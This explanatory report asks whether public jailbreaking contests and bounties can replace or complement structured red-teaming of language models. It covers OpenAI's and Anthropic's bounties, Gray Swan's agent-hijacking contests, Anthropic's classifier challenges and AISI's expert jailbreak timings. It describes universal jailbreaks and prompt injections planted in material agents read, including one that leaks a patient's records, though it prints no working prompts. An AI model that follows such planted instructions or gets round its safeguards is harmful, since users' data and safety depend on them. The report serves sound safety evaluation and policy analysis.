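# Can public jailbreaking replace or complement structured red-teaming of deployed language models?

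## What separates public jailbreaking from structured red-teaming?

Public jailbreaking and structured red-teaming can both show whether the safety measures on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hold under attack. Once a model is deployed, meaning that customers can use it, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak it. Many people do, for fun, reputation, prize money or the forbidden answer itself. In structured red-teaming, developers or governments choose the testers and give them a plan to follow. The two activities can look identical, since in both a person types prompts to see whether the safety measures fail. They differ in who the testers are, what they are aiming at and what happens to the results.

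### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teams

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Many also add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they flag as harmful. Developers may also monitor use for signs of abuse, and restrict or close accounts. An attacker who gets past one safeguard can therefore still be stopped by another.

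A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a public contest in attacking language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, one challenge was to make a model reveal a fake credit card number. If a contestant asks for the number and the model refuses, the refusal is a safeguard, and an input that gets the model to reveal the number anyway is a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are mostly instructions in ordinary language, and they need no access to the model's inner workings, which is why the public can take part.

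Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, such as revealing a particular number, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so its user can ask many questions without finding a new technique for each. Finding either kind does not establish uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model's help than with the tools they already have. A model may break its rules and still provide only information that is available in a library.

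The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for groups that played the Soviet Union in simulations, against a "blue team" that played the United States. Computer security adopted it for professionals who attack a building or network as a real intruder would, and AI developers borrowed it from there. CSET points out that the term lost part of its meaning in the move to AI, because typing clever prompts is more like stress-testing software than breaking in. A team that only types prompts will not notice that somebody could steal the model or tamper with its training data.

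### From uninvited attempts to government testing

Practices range from informal to structured. At the informal end, a user experiments on an ordinary account, without being asked or given a target, and either posts what works online or keeps it private. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces how this kind of public probing developed alongside companies' own red teams. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, list studies that collected jailbreaks from public websites and measured how well they worked.

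Public competitions are open, scored contests in which people attack models for prizes or rank. At DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to attack eight models. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives more detail on a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. It drew 504 registrants, of whom 217 solved at least one of 11 challenges. Anyone could enter, but the contest had a good deal of structure. The organisers wrote every challenge, usually a chatbot with something to protect, such as paywalled data or private performance reviews. The platform logged each solution with a time and an anonymous identifier. The organisers graded only the outcome, so teams that solved the final challenge in an unplanned way still got credit.

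A public demo is similar. A developer puts a guarded model on a website for a limited period and invites anyone to try to jailbreak it. Participants usually attack a single system, the one the developer wants to learn about.

Bounties are standing or time-limited offers to pay outsiders for reports of qualifying flaws. What qualifies varies a lot between programmes. In a vetted bounty, outsiders apply, and the developer admits some of them, who then sign a confidentiality agreement. They practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before anyone publishes it.

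At the tight end stands testing by specialists under contract, or by a government body. Feffer and colleagues found that developers gave expert teams fewer limits on time and computing power than they gave crowds, and sometimes a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Two of the exercises they studied went on for six or seven months before release. Governments have built units for this work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which runs secure tests of the most capable models and their safeguards. (The odd name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

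The table shows how each practice is usually arranged, though individual programmes differ. The grader is the person or software that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

| Practice | Who takes part | Who picks the target | Access | Who grades | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited attempts | Anyone with an account | The attacker | The public product | The attacker, or readers of the post | Everybody, if the attacker posts; otherwise perhaps nobody |
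| Open competition | Anyone who registers | The organiser | Models or scenarios that the organiser supplies | A program or judges, under announced rules | The organiser sees the logs; the public sees rankings and sometimes a report |
| Public demo | Anyone who visits | The developer | One guarded model, for a limited period | The developer's staff or program | The developer sees every attempt; the public sees what the developer publishes |
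| Vetted bounty | Outsiders who apply and gain admission | The developer | The product, sometimes before release | The developer's staff, often with a program's help | The developer; testers owe confidentiality |
| Contracted or government testing | Specialists whom the developer or agency picks | The developer, the agency or both | Anything from the public product to a model without safeguards | The testers and whoever commissioned them | The developer and the agency; the public may get a summary |

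Where to divide this scale is partly a matter of convenience, but the most useful division is by how testers are chosen, because that limits what an organiser can ask for and what anyone can later infer. An organiser can assign a chosen tester to a dull part of the system, but volunteers test what they like, and little is known about the people who didn't take part. Here, "public jailbreaking" means attempts by self-selected outsiders to break a model's safeguards, whether uninvited or drawn by an open prize. "Structured red-teaming" means planned adversarial testing with chosen testers, defined targets, set access and recorded results. Open competitions and public demos count as public jailbreaking, however carefully they are scored. Vetted bounties are a mixed form, because outsiders volunteer but the developer decides who gets in, names the target and keeps the findings private. A success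 in such a bounty is therefore weak evidence of what an open crowd would have done.

### Official definitions

In the US, NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, AI 600-1, defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing exercise" that probes a system for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The wording is almost identical to that of the October 2023 executive order on AI, which, as Feffer and colleagues quote it, assigned the work "most often" to dedicated red teams. NIST includes a wider range of testers. It lists red-teaming by the general public, by experts, by a combination of the two, and by people working with AI, and it classifies red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback".

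NIST counts members of the general public as red-teamers if they take part in an organised exercise. They bring their own experience as ordinary users, and the organiser may give them instructions and materials. NIST notes that this approach works better with large groups. The definition covers a contestant at DEF CON but not someone who independently posts a jailbreak, because that person was not part of an exercise. A developer that only ran an open contest can therefore truthfully say, in NIST's terms, that it red-teamed its model.

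NIST also warns that attempts at jailbreaking may not systematically assess whether a system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does what it is intended to do and keeps doing it. NIST accepts that red-teaming can happen before or after release, but its guidance covers only the period before, so anyone testing a deployed model has to adapt it.

No successor to AI 600-1 has appeared. The profile belongs to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary scheme whose first version NIST is revising, and NIST's web page for the scheme still lists the profile and no replacement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a newer NIST draft, continues a separate series on attack terminology, though it could be mistaken for a successor. It sorts attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) presents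 the draft as focused on "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. NIST released it on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

Companies can define red-teaming as they like. NVIDIA describes red-teaming of language models as manual, playful, limit-seeking and never malicious, and red-teamers as people who embrace the chaotic side of the work. By that description, a hobbyist who breaks chatbots for fun is a red-teamer, while a carefully planned automated test hardly qualifies.

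### How much structure do professionals have?

Feffer and colleagues doubt that professional red-teaming is as structured as this comparison assumes. They examined six exercises with public reports: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the DEF CON contest. They found that "red-teaming is ill-structured". Some organisers ran a single round and others ran many. Most told their testers to look for something as vague as "harmful" behaviour. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of failures, and only one to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Developers seldom explained their remedies in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. None of the six exercises ended in a decision to hold back the model. Research was no more uniform. Across 104 papers, some assumed an attacker who could only type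 prompts, and others assumed one who could poison the training data. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

The objection is serious, but two of the six exercises, at DEF CON and on the early Claude, used crowds, so part of the criticism applies to them. Crowdworkers under time limits kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The complaints about secrecy and missing standards apply more to the expert teams; organisers often disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what the experts cost. The sample is also small, dates from the first years of commercial chatbots, and contains only what companies chose to reveal. Feffer and colleagues themselves add that in every case red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

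Paying a team does not by itself make its red-teaming structured. A hired team with vague instructions and no written record falls short of the definition above, which requires defined targets and recorded results. Comparing the most careless public jailbreaking with the best professional work would therefore be unfair.

Feffer and colleagues also noted that none of the six organisers had tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and generous resources. Uninvited jailbreakers come close to this arrangement, since they have no instructions and, if they care enough, can spend as much of their free time as they like. But they lack the subject experts that Feffer and colleagues thought necessary to judge how bad the output is.

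### Three jobs, and what it would take to replace a tester

Whether one kind of testing can replace another depends on what the testing is for. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers ask whether an exercise should illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. This section similarly distinguishes between finding flaws, estimating how hard a system is to break, and covering the range of harms. One method can replace another if it does the same job as well, and complements it if it adds something the other lacks. How public jailbreaking and structured red-teaming compare on these terms differs for each purpose.

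Finding flaws is the simplest goal of red-teaming. One successful attack is enough to reveal a flaw, and it hardly matters how many people failed before it. Public jailbreaking would replace structured red-teaming for this goal if outsiders found flaws at least as serious as those chosen testers find, about as early, and if the developer learned of them in a form it could act on. It would complement structured red-teaming if it found even a few flaws that the chosen testers had missed.

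Estimating how hard a system is to break takes much more record-keeping. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful, and such a share depends heavily on its denominator. For the final challenge of the HackerOne contest, Bozdemir and colleagues count 74 solutions, which is 14.7% of everyone who registered, 34.1% of the "active" players, who by definition had already solved something, and about 44% of the active players who opened the challenge. Jailbreaks posted online usually have no public denominator, since people rarely post their failures. To replace structured red-teaming for this purpose, public testing would have to produce an estimate based on known effort and skill, for the kind of attacker the developer worries about. It could complement structured red-teaming just by adding, for example, a wider range of skill or a more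 realistic motive.

Coverage is the range of harms, languages, users and product features that a test examines. A test that finds no problems still counts toward coverage, because an area where testing found nothing is different from one that nobody tested. Public jailbreaking could replace a planned test only if someone could show that the crowd had put real effort into every item the plan would have contained. It could complement the plan just by coming across something the planners had not thought to list.

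In all three cases, it is easier to show that public jailbreaking can complement structured red-teaming than that it can replace it. Bozdemir and colleagues argue that combining competitions, bounties and red-teaming gives breadth, depth and realism. They may well be right, but they did not test this with their contest data, and HackerOne, which co-ran the contest, runs bounties as a business. Showing that public testing is a complement would justify adding it to the budget, but cutting the chosen testers would be justified only if public testing could do every job they were doing.

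## How are outsiders paid to break safeguards, and what do the rules reward?

Volunteers choose what to test, so a developer that wants them to attack a particular safeguard has to offer an incentive, usually money. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and AI developers have adopted the practice and much of its paperwork.

A bounty can reach people whom no recruiter would think of. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a Melbourne lawyer outperformed everyone else on the original site. Bounties are also cheap, at least in prize money, because a developer can let hundreds of people try and pay only those who succeed.

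Some of these people would attack the models anyway. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a security engineer at a games company who took up jailbreaking for fun, partly because he enjoyed watching models fail. A programme gives someone like him permission to test and someone to report his findings to. In its policy on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties, OpenAI promises "safe harbor" to researchers who follow its rules, meaning it treats their testing as authorised.

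In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% gave outsiders no channel for reporting a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, think bounties for getting past safeguards could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They have also suggested principles for running such bounties, which draw on AISI's experience of judging an Arena contest, according to Professional Security.

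### OpenAI's public and private programmes

OpenAI pays the public for ways to hijack other people's AI agents, but it pays for jailbreaks only in a private programme. OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The main target is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads during a task, causing it to leak the user's data or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for leaks of its proprietary information and for ways around account bans. Quinn reports a top payment of $7,500.

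Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's rewards. For example, OpenAI won't pay someone for getting a model to use rude language or return information anybody could find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm, if OpenAI could take "discrete remediation steps" to fix it. It also excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*.

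The private programme pays for universal jailbreaks that get biological information out of a model. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions in a fresh chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first team to do this with several prompts would get $10,000. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five, all about biology, and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. OpenAI could still pay for partial successes at its discretion.

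On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 dropped out of scope later that month. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, that agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

OpenAI's next increase, in November 2026, was for ordinary security bugs. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product now earns a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical security bugs, but less than for the most severe ones. It normally pays members of the public nothing for reporting a narrow jailbreak.

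### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic also concentrates on universal jailbreaks about weapons, but it has raised its top reward more gradually. In 2024 it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for breaking unreleased safeguards. Anthropic (2025) then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system that blocks requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It kept the programme invite-only so it could give testers timely feedback.

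Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (terms dated 16 March 2026). Outsiders can apply at any time, and those accepted receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Anthropic sets the payment by its "sole criteria and discretion", on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants may say that they take part, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

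The programme also aims to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that concerned biological threats and came from public platforms such as social media. It says it wants to "incentivize" such reports, but it lists no separate price for them, and a jailbreak copied from a forum is unlikely to count as novel. Setting a price might also invite abuse, since someone could post a jailbreak under a false name and then get paid for reporting it. More recently, Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model.

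### The relaunched Arena

Gray Swan reopened the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November. The contest rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent under test. Gray Swan bars participants from this and future contests if it catches them ignoring an agent that misbehaves. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public site is guarded. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with unguarded models, and admits only vetted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

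Gray Swan does not appear to have published the results. On 3 November, the day after the last scenarios were due, its *Latest News* listed only the launch. Gray Swan also took some time to report on earlier contests.

Fredrikson also said that the pool of people able and willing to do this work has shrunk. In 2024, the contests targeted chatbots, and a clever contestant could usually break even the best-guarded models within about a day. Models have become more robust since then, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up a test environment and plant material where the agent will find it. The Arena's community on the chat service Discord grew to about 15,000 and has stayed there, but Fredrikson said it "definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested.

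This is one executive's impression, and he gave it while promoting an Arena with new beginners' challenges and training certificates. But Gray Swan advertises the Arena as the world's largest AI red-teaming network, so he had little reason to invent a shortage. The membership figures don't show whether there is one. By 1 December Gray Swan (2026) was claiming more than 23,000 red-teamers, though it may have been counting something other than Discord members. Far fewer people take part in any one contest. An earlier injection contest drew 464, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), and that number should matter more than total membership to a developer that relies on the Arena for skilled testers.

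### Who earns the money?

When a developer pays only for success, most of the people who try earn nothing. In the 2025 public demo of its classifiers, Anthropic paid out $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of attempts. That averages roughly $15 an hour, but four entrants shared all the money, an average of $13,750 each, and the rest earned nothing. If the four had spent 100 hours each (an invented figure), they would have made about $137 an hour, and Anthropic would have paid no prizes for the other 3,300 hours.

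The crowd looks cheaper for a developer than contracted testers, who would have charged $370,000 for the same 3,700 hours at, say, $100 an hour. But this comparison overstates the crowd's value, because the total includes hours from people who had no real chance of success, and a developer can't direct any of the participants to a neglected part of the system.

The pay also affects who takes part. The games-company engineer interviewed by Forbes made $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 Arena challenges, or about $10 a challenge, which is little for a well-paid software engineer. People who accept such low pay mostly want something besides money. Gray Swan seems to know this, since its first contest offered winners priority for jobs and internships, and the new Arena can lead to invitations to work on real testing engagements. Someone with the right skills and a demanding job has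 little reason to take part unless they enjoy it.

### What the prize rules encourage

A prize for the first winner encourages speed and discourages sharing, because an entrant with half a solution gains nothing by showing it to a rival who might have the other half. The $10,000 that OpenAI offered in 2025 for a solution using several prompts at least gave teams a lesser goal than finding a single prompt that worked on every question. Without such a prize, an entrant whose technique works on four questions out of five has to hope for a discretionary award or keep working in private.

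The same rule puts off people who arrive late. Suppose that *n* equally able people enter, and that each has a chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak before the deadline. If only the first winner gets the prize, each entrant can expect

prize × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *n*,

which is the chance that anybody succeeds, divided equally among the entrants. With a prize of $25,000 and a 2% chance of success, somebody working alone can expect $500. With 100 entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, and each can expect only $217. If OpenAI paid every winner in full, the figure would stay at $500 however many people entered, but OpenAI's own expected bill would rise from about $21,700 to $50,000. A single prize limits what the developer can lose, and the entrants bear the cost.

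Real latecomers do worse than this because their rivals have a head start. OpenAI admitted people to the GPT-5.5 programme in successive cohorts, so later testers could have been working towards a prize that somebody had already won. When OpenAI raised the reward in July, it did not specify whether a second winner would get anything. Anthropic's rule is better for latecomers because it pays for each novel jailbreak, but two people who find the same technique still compete to report it first.

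Both companies have a good reason to pay for universal jailbreaks, because somebody trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions, and a technique that unlocks only one of them provides little help. But someone who finds a narrow jailbreak has no financial reason to report it, and might post it, keep it or spend weeks trying to widen it. Narrow jailbreaks can also be serious. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks allows a higher rating when the output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

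Points and rankings encourage volume. Gray Swan's first contest had $40,000 in prizes, and its goal was to break as many models as possible, as quickly as possible (Dziemian, 2024, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). In the 2025 contest that AISI helped to judge, entrants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). The contest paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. That is a lot of data for the money, but much of it may repeat the same few ideas, because a contestant who finds a technique that works has good reason to try it on every other model and target before looking for a new one. Crowdworkers on a time limit behaved similarly in the early tests that Feffer and colleagues reviewed.

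Organisers can work against this. Gray Swan released the 44 target behaviours of that contest in four waves, which kept giving contestants something new to attack. Organisers can also pay for evidence, as they did at a 2024 DEF CON event by offering bounties for good reports that a model had violated its model card, the document in which a developer describes how the model should behave. According to *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, each report had to stick to a single topic and include a supporting dataset, so a contestant could not get paid for one lucky answer.

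Paying for evidence also helps reduce junk reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some written by AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI instead pays a 15% bonus for security reports with a reproducible demonstration. Jailbreak bounties are vulnerable to the same problem because a model can write a plausible account of a dangerous answer it never gave, and the developer needs an expert to check whether the answer is dangerous.

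### Is a jailbreak a bug?

OpenAI and Google both argue that most jailbreaks don't belong in a bounty program. In its Bugcrowd policy as of November 2025, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. The policy put jailbreaks out of scope unless they had a further, verifiable effect on security. OpenAI told ITPro that its newer Safety Bug Bounty pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements" (*OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*).

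Google also excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections when it set up a bounty for its AI products, with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google did not think a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google does pay when an attack on an AI product has a concrete result, such as a change to a victim's account.

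Bounties for ordinary software rely on being able to tell one flaw from another. If a flaw lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, an engineer can reproduce it, find the faulty code and fix it. If ten people report the flaw, the company can trace all ten reports to the same code and pay once. This is harder with jailbreaks. CSET notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely, because data shapes the models rather than a programmer's logic. With no faulty line of code to fix, the developer may block one wording and find that a slightly different one still works. It then has to decide whether the second wording counts as a new flaw, which determines whether the person who reported it gets paid.

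Developers can learn from a jailbreak even if they can't patch it like a bug. They can add reported cases, and variations on them, to the training data of a separate classifier, which they can update without retraining the main model. Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. They think the problem is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

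Some of the best evidence for the reply comes from OpenAI, which built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trains its production models on the attacks it produces. One type of prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI also cites its programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as a reason to believe that GPT-6 Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

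These are the company's own measurements, and the GPT-Red result comes from training the model, not a classifier. An automated attacker can supply far more examples of a weakness than someone who sends in one report. The result shows that retraining can stop nearly all attacks of a known type when the developer has many examples, but it is less clear how much a single outside report would help. Retraining a classifier to block more attacks may also make it block more innocent requests. Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will have no near-term remedy because they exploit a fundamental ability of the model.

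OpenAI's private bounty shows that a developer can at least make it simple to decide whom to pay. OpenAI fixed the questions in advance and required a single prompt that gets the model to answer all of them. This gave it a clear test of success, so it can identify a winner without knowing how to repair the weakness. That is probably enough for biology, where even one success would be alarming.

If reports are valuable mainly as training material, however, the current prizes seem to favor broad techniques too heavily. A classifier would benefit from many varied examples, including narrow ones, and a developer could pay a little for each. OpenAI and Anthropic instead offer tens of thousands of dollars for one broad technique. Outsiders can report narrow jailbreaks to OpenAI through a feedback form and to Google through its products, but neither company normally pays for them.

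## Do crowds find flaws that chosen testers miss?

A prize can attract hundreds of people to attack a safeguard, but they may find only what a hired team would have found. Checking this requires giving a crowd and a chosen team the same system, questions and rules, then comparing their results. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest is a pair of tests that Anthropic ran on its Constitutional Classifiers, first with people it had invited and then with anyone who visited a website.

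### Anthropic's two tests

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company first asked independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype that guarded its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. It gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single technique got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak.

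The prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38%.

Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged entrants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as a series of levels. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

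| | Invited bounty | Open demo |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype classifiers | Later version, which refused fewer harmless requests |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, all about chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

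The open crowd in the demo found one universal jailbreak, and the chosen testers in the bounty found none. That difference doesn't settle which group is better at finding them. The demo accounts for 3,700 of the 6,700 hours, so if both groups were equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any given hour, a single find would come from the demo about 55% of the time. Three other demo entrants passed every level, but that doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic doesn't say how many people in the bounty got all ten answers by using several techniques.

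The demo was probably also easier. It had fewer questions, all on one subject, and a system that Anthropic had made less strict. An automated grader, which made occasional mistakes, told entrants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so entrants could keep working on the same target. On a live product, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and then updated the classifiers. Anthropic says the instant grading and unchanged classifiers gave entrants advantages over a real attacker, but mentions neither in its account of the bounty.

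Bounty participants also worked longer, averaging about 16 hours each over two months, compared with about 11 hours each within a week for demo participants. The 339 people in the demo may have been more capable than a typical public group. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also its total for the whole demo, so the total apparently excludes anyone who failed that question. The universal jailbreak came from two people who had entered as a team.

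Chosen testers may still have been able to break the classifiers, despite the bounty's failure. Anthropic also had Gray Swan, AISI and the testing company Haize Labs attack other prototypes. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, a small group of specialists. In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that his team had found a number of attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, reported them to Anthropic and helped to fix them. He didn't say which version his team broke, so its results can't be compared directly with either of Anthropic's tests. But they make it hard to argue that only an open crowd could have beaten this kind of safeguard.

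### What 2,000 contestants broke

A far larger crowd, almost 2,000 people, entered the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge in 2025. Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April with funding from AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper by Gray Swan and AISI staff, describes the design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios by hand, each with an AI agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a definition of success. In one, the contestant had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Contestants didn't know which of the 22 models they were attacking. An automated grader judged their attempts immediately, and they could appeal to experts at AISI.

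*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the contestants broke every model repeatedly, on every type of behaviour they were asked to elicit. Their 62,000 successes were only 3.4% of all attempts, but the success rate was 12.7% when counted by session, as the organisers preferred. Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they planted an attack in material the agent would read, and in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

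Attacks succeeded much less often against some models than others, and least often against Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organisers think this may have made it look weaker than it was, perhaps because contestants had already had weeks of practice. The organisers later replayed a selection of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With up to 100 attempts, they succeeded on nearly all of the behaviours for most models.

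The contest can't show that the crowd found flaws experts would have missed, because no chosen team had a month to work on the same scenarios. Experts might also have broken all 22 models. If both groups can break every model, the number of broken models doesn't show which group is better, so they have to be compared on how quickly they work or how serious the flaws they find are.

The crowd's clearest advantage was coverage. Contestants averaged about 1,860 attempts on each of the 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 scenarios. One person making an attempt every minute would need 15 working years to make that many attempts in total. AISI used the data to check whether more capable models are harder to break, and found that capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. A small team that spends hours on each system would struggle to collect enough data for this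 analysis.

The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. When the organisers compared successful attacks by wording, they found groups of near-copies that had worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One reusable prompt succeeded on 58% of the behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A developer who received all 62,000 successful attacks would therefore have far fewer separate flaws to fix. This weakens the case that a larger crowd would keep producing new ideas at the same rate.

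### How long experts need

Specialists can find jailbreaks very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested in the two years covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, while the second took more than seven hours.

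AISI's expert got the ten-minute result by looking up a weakness that was already public and exploiting it, while the later system required a new technique. A chosen team can therefore be fast partly because other people have published what they found. AISI doesn't say who published this weakness, and it may not have come from public jailbreaking, since academics publish jailbreaks too.

The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject. Davies said that one model took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different developers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. He thinks these differences are why news about jailbreaks is confusing. A developer reports that its model is robust on the subject it has worked hardest to protect, and within a day or so somebody on social media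 gets it to say something toxic.

Experts were still finding jailbreaks in 2026. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

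Comparing AISI's seven hours with the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's demo is a poor way to judge experts against volunteers, because the systems were different and the two figures count different things. The demo's total includes the time that unsuccessful entrants spent. AISI's figure covers only the work that led to its own success, and leaves out the years its staff had spent learning how to attack models. The winning pair's hours would make a fairer comparison, but Anthropic didn't publish them. Davies himself calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric".

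But even a rough measure can show a large difference, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. If so, adding inexperienced people to a test of a well-defended system adds many hours of work but little chance of finding a flaw. This would also help explain why 183 people failed for two months to get past a kind of safeguard that a few specialists defeated.

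### People against software

Developers can also attack their own models privately, at any time, with software that writes and revises attacks. A crowd is worth the trouble only if it finds flaws that the software and the experts miss.

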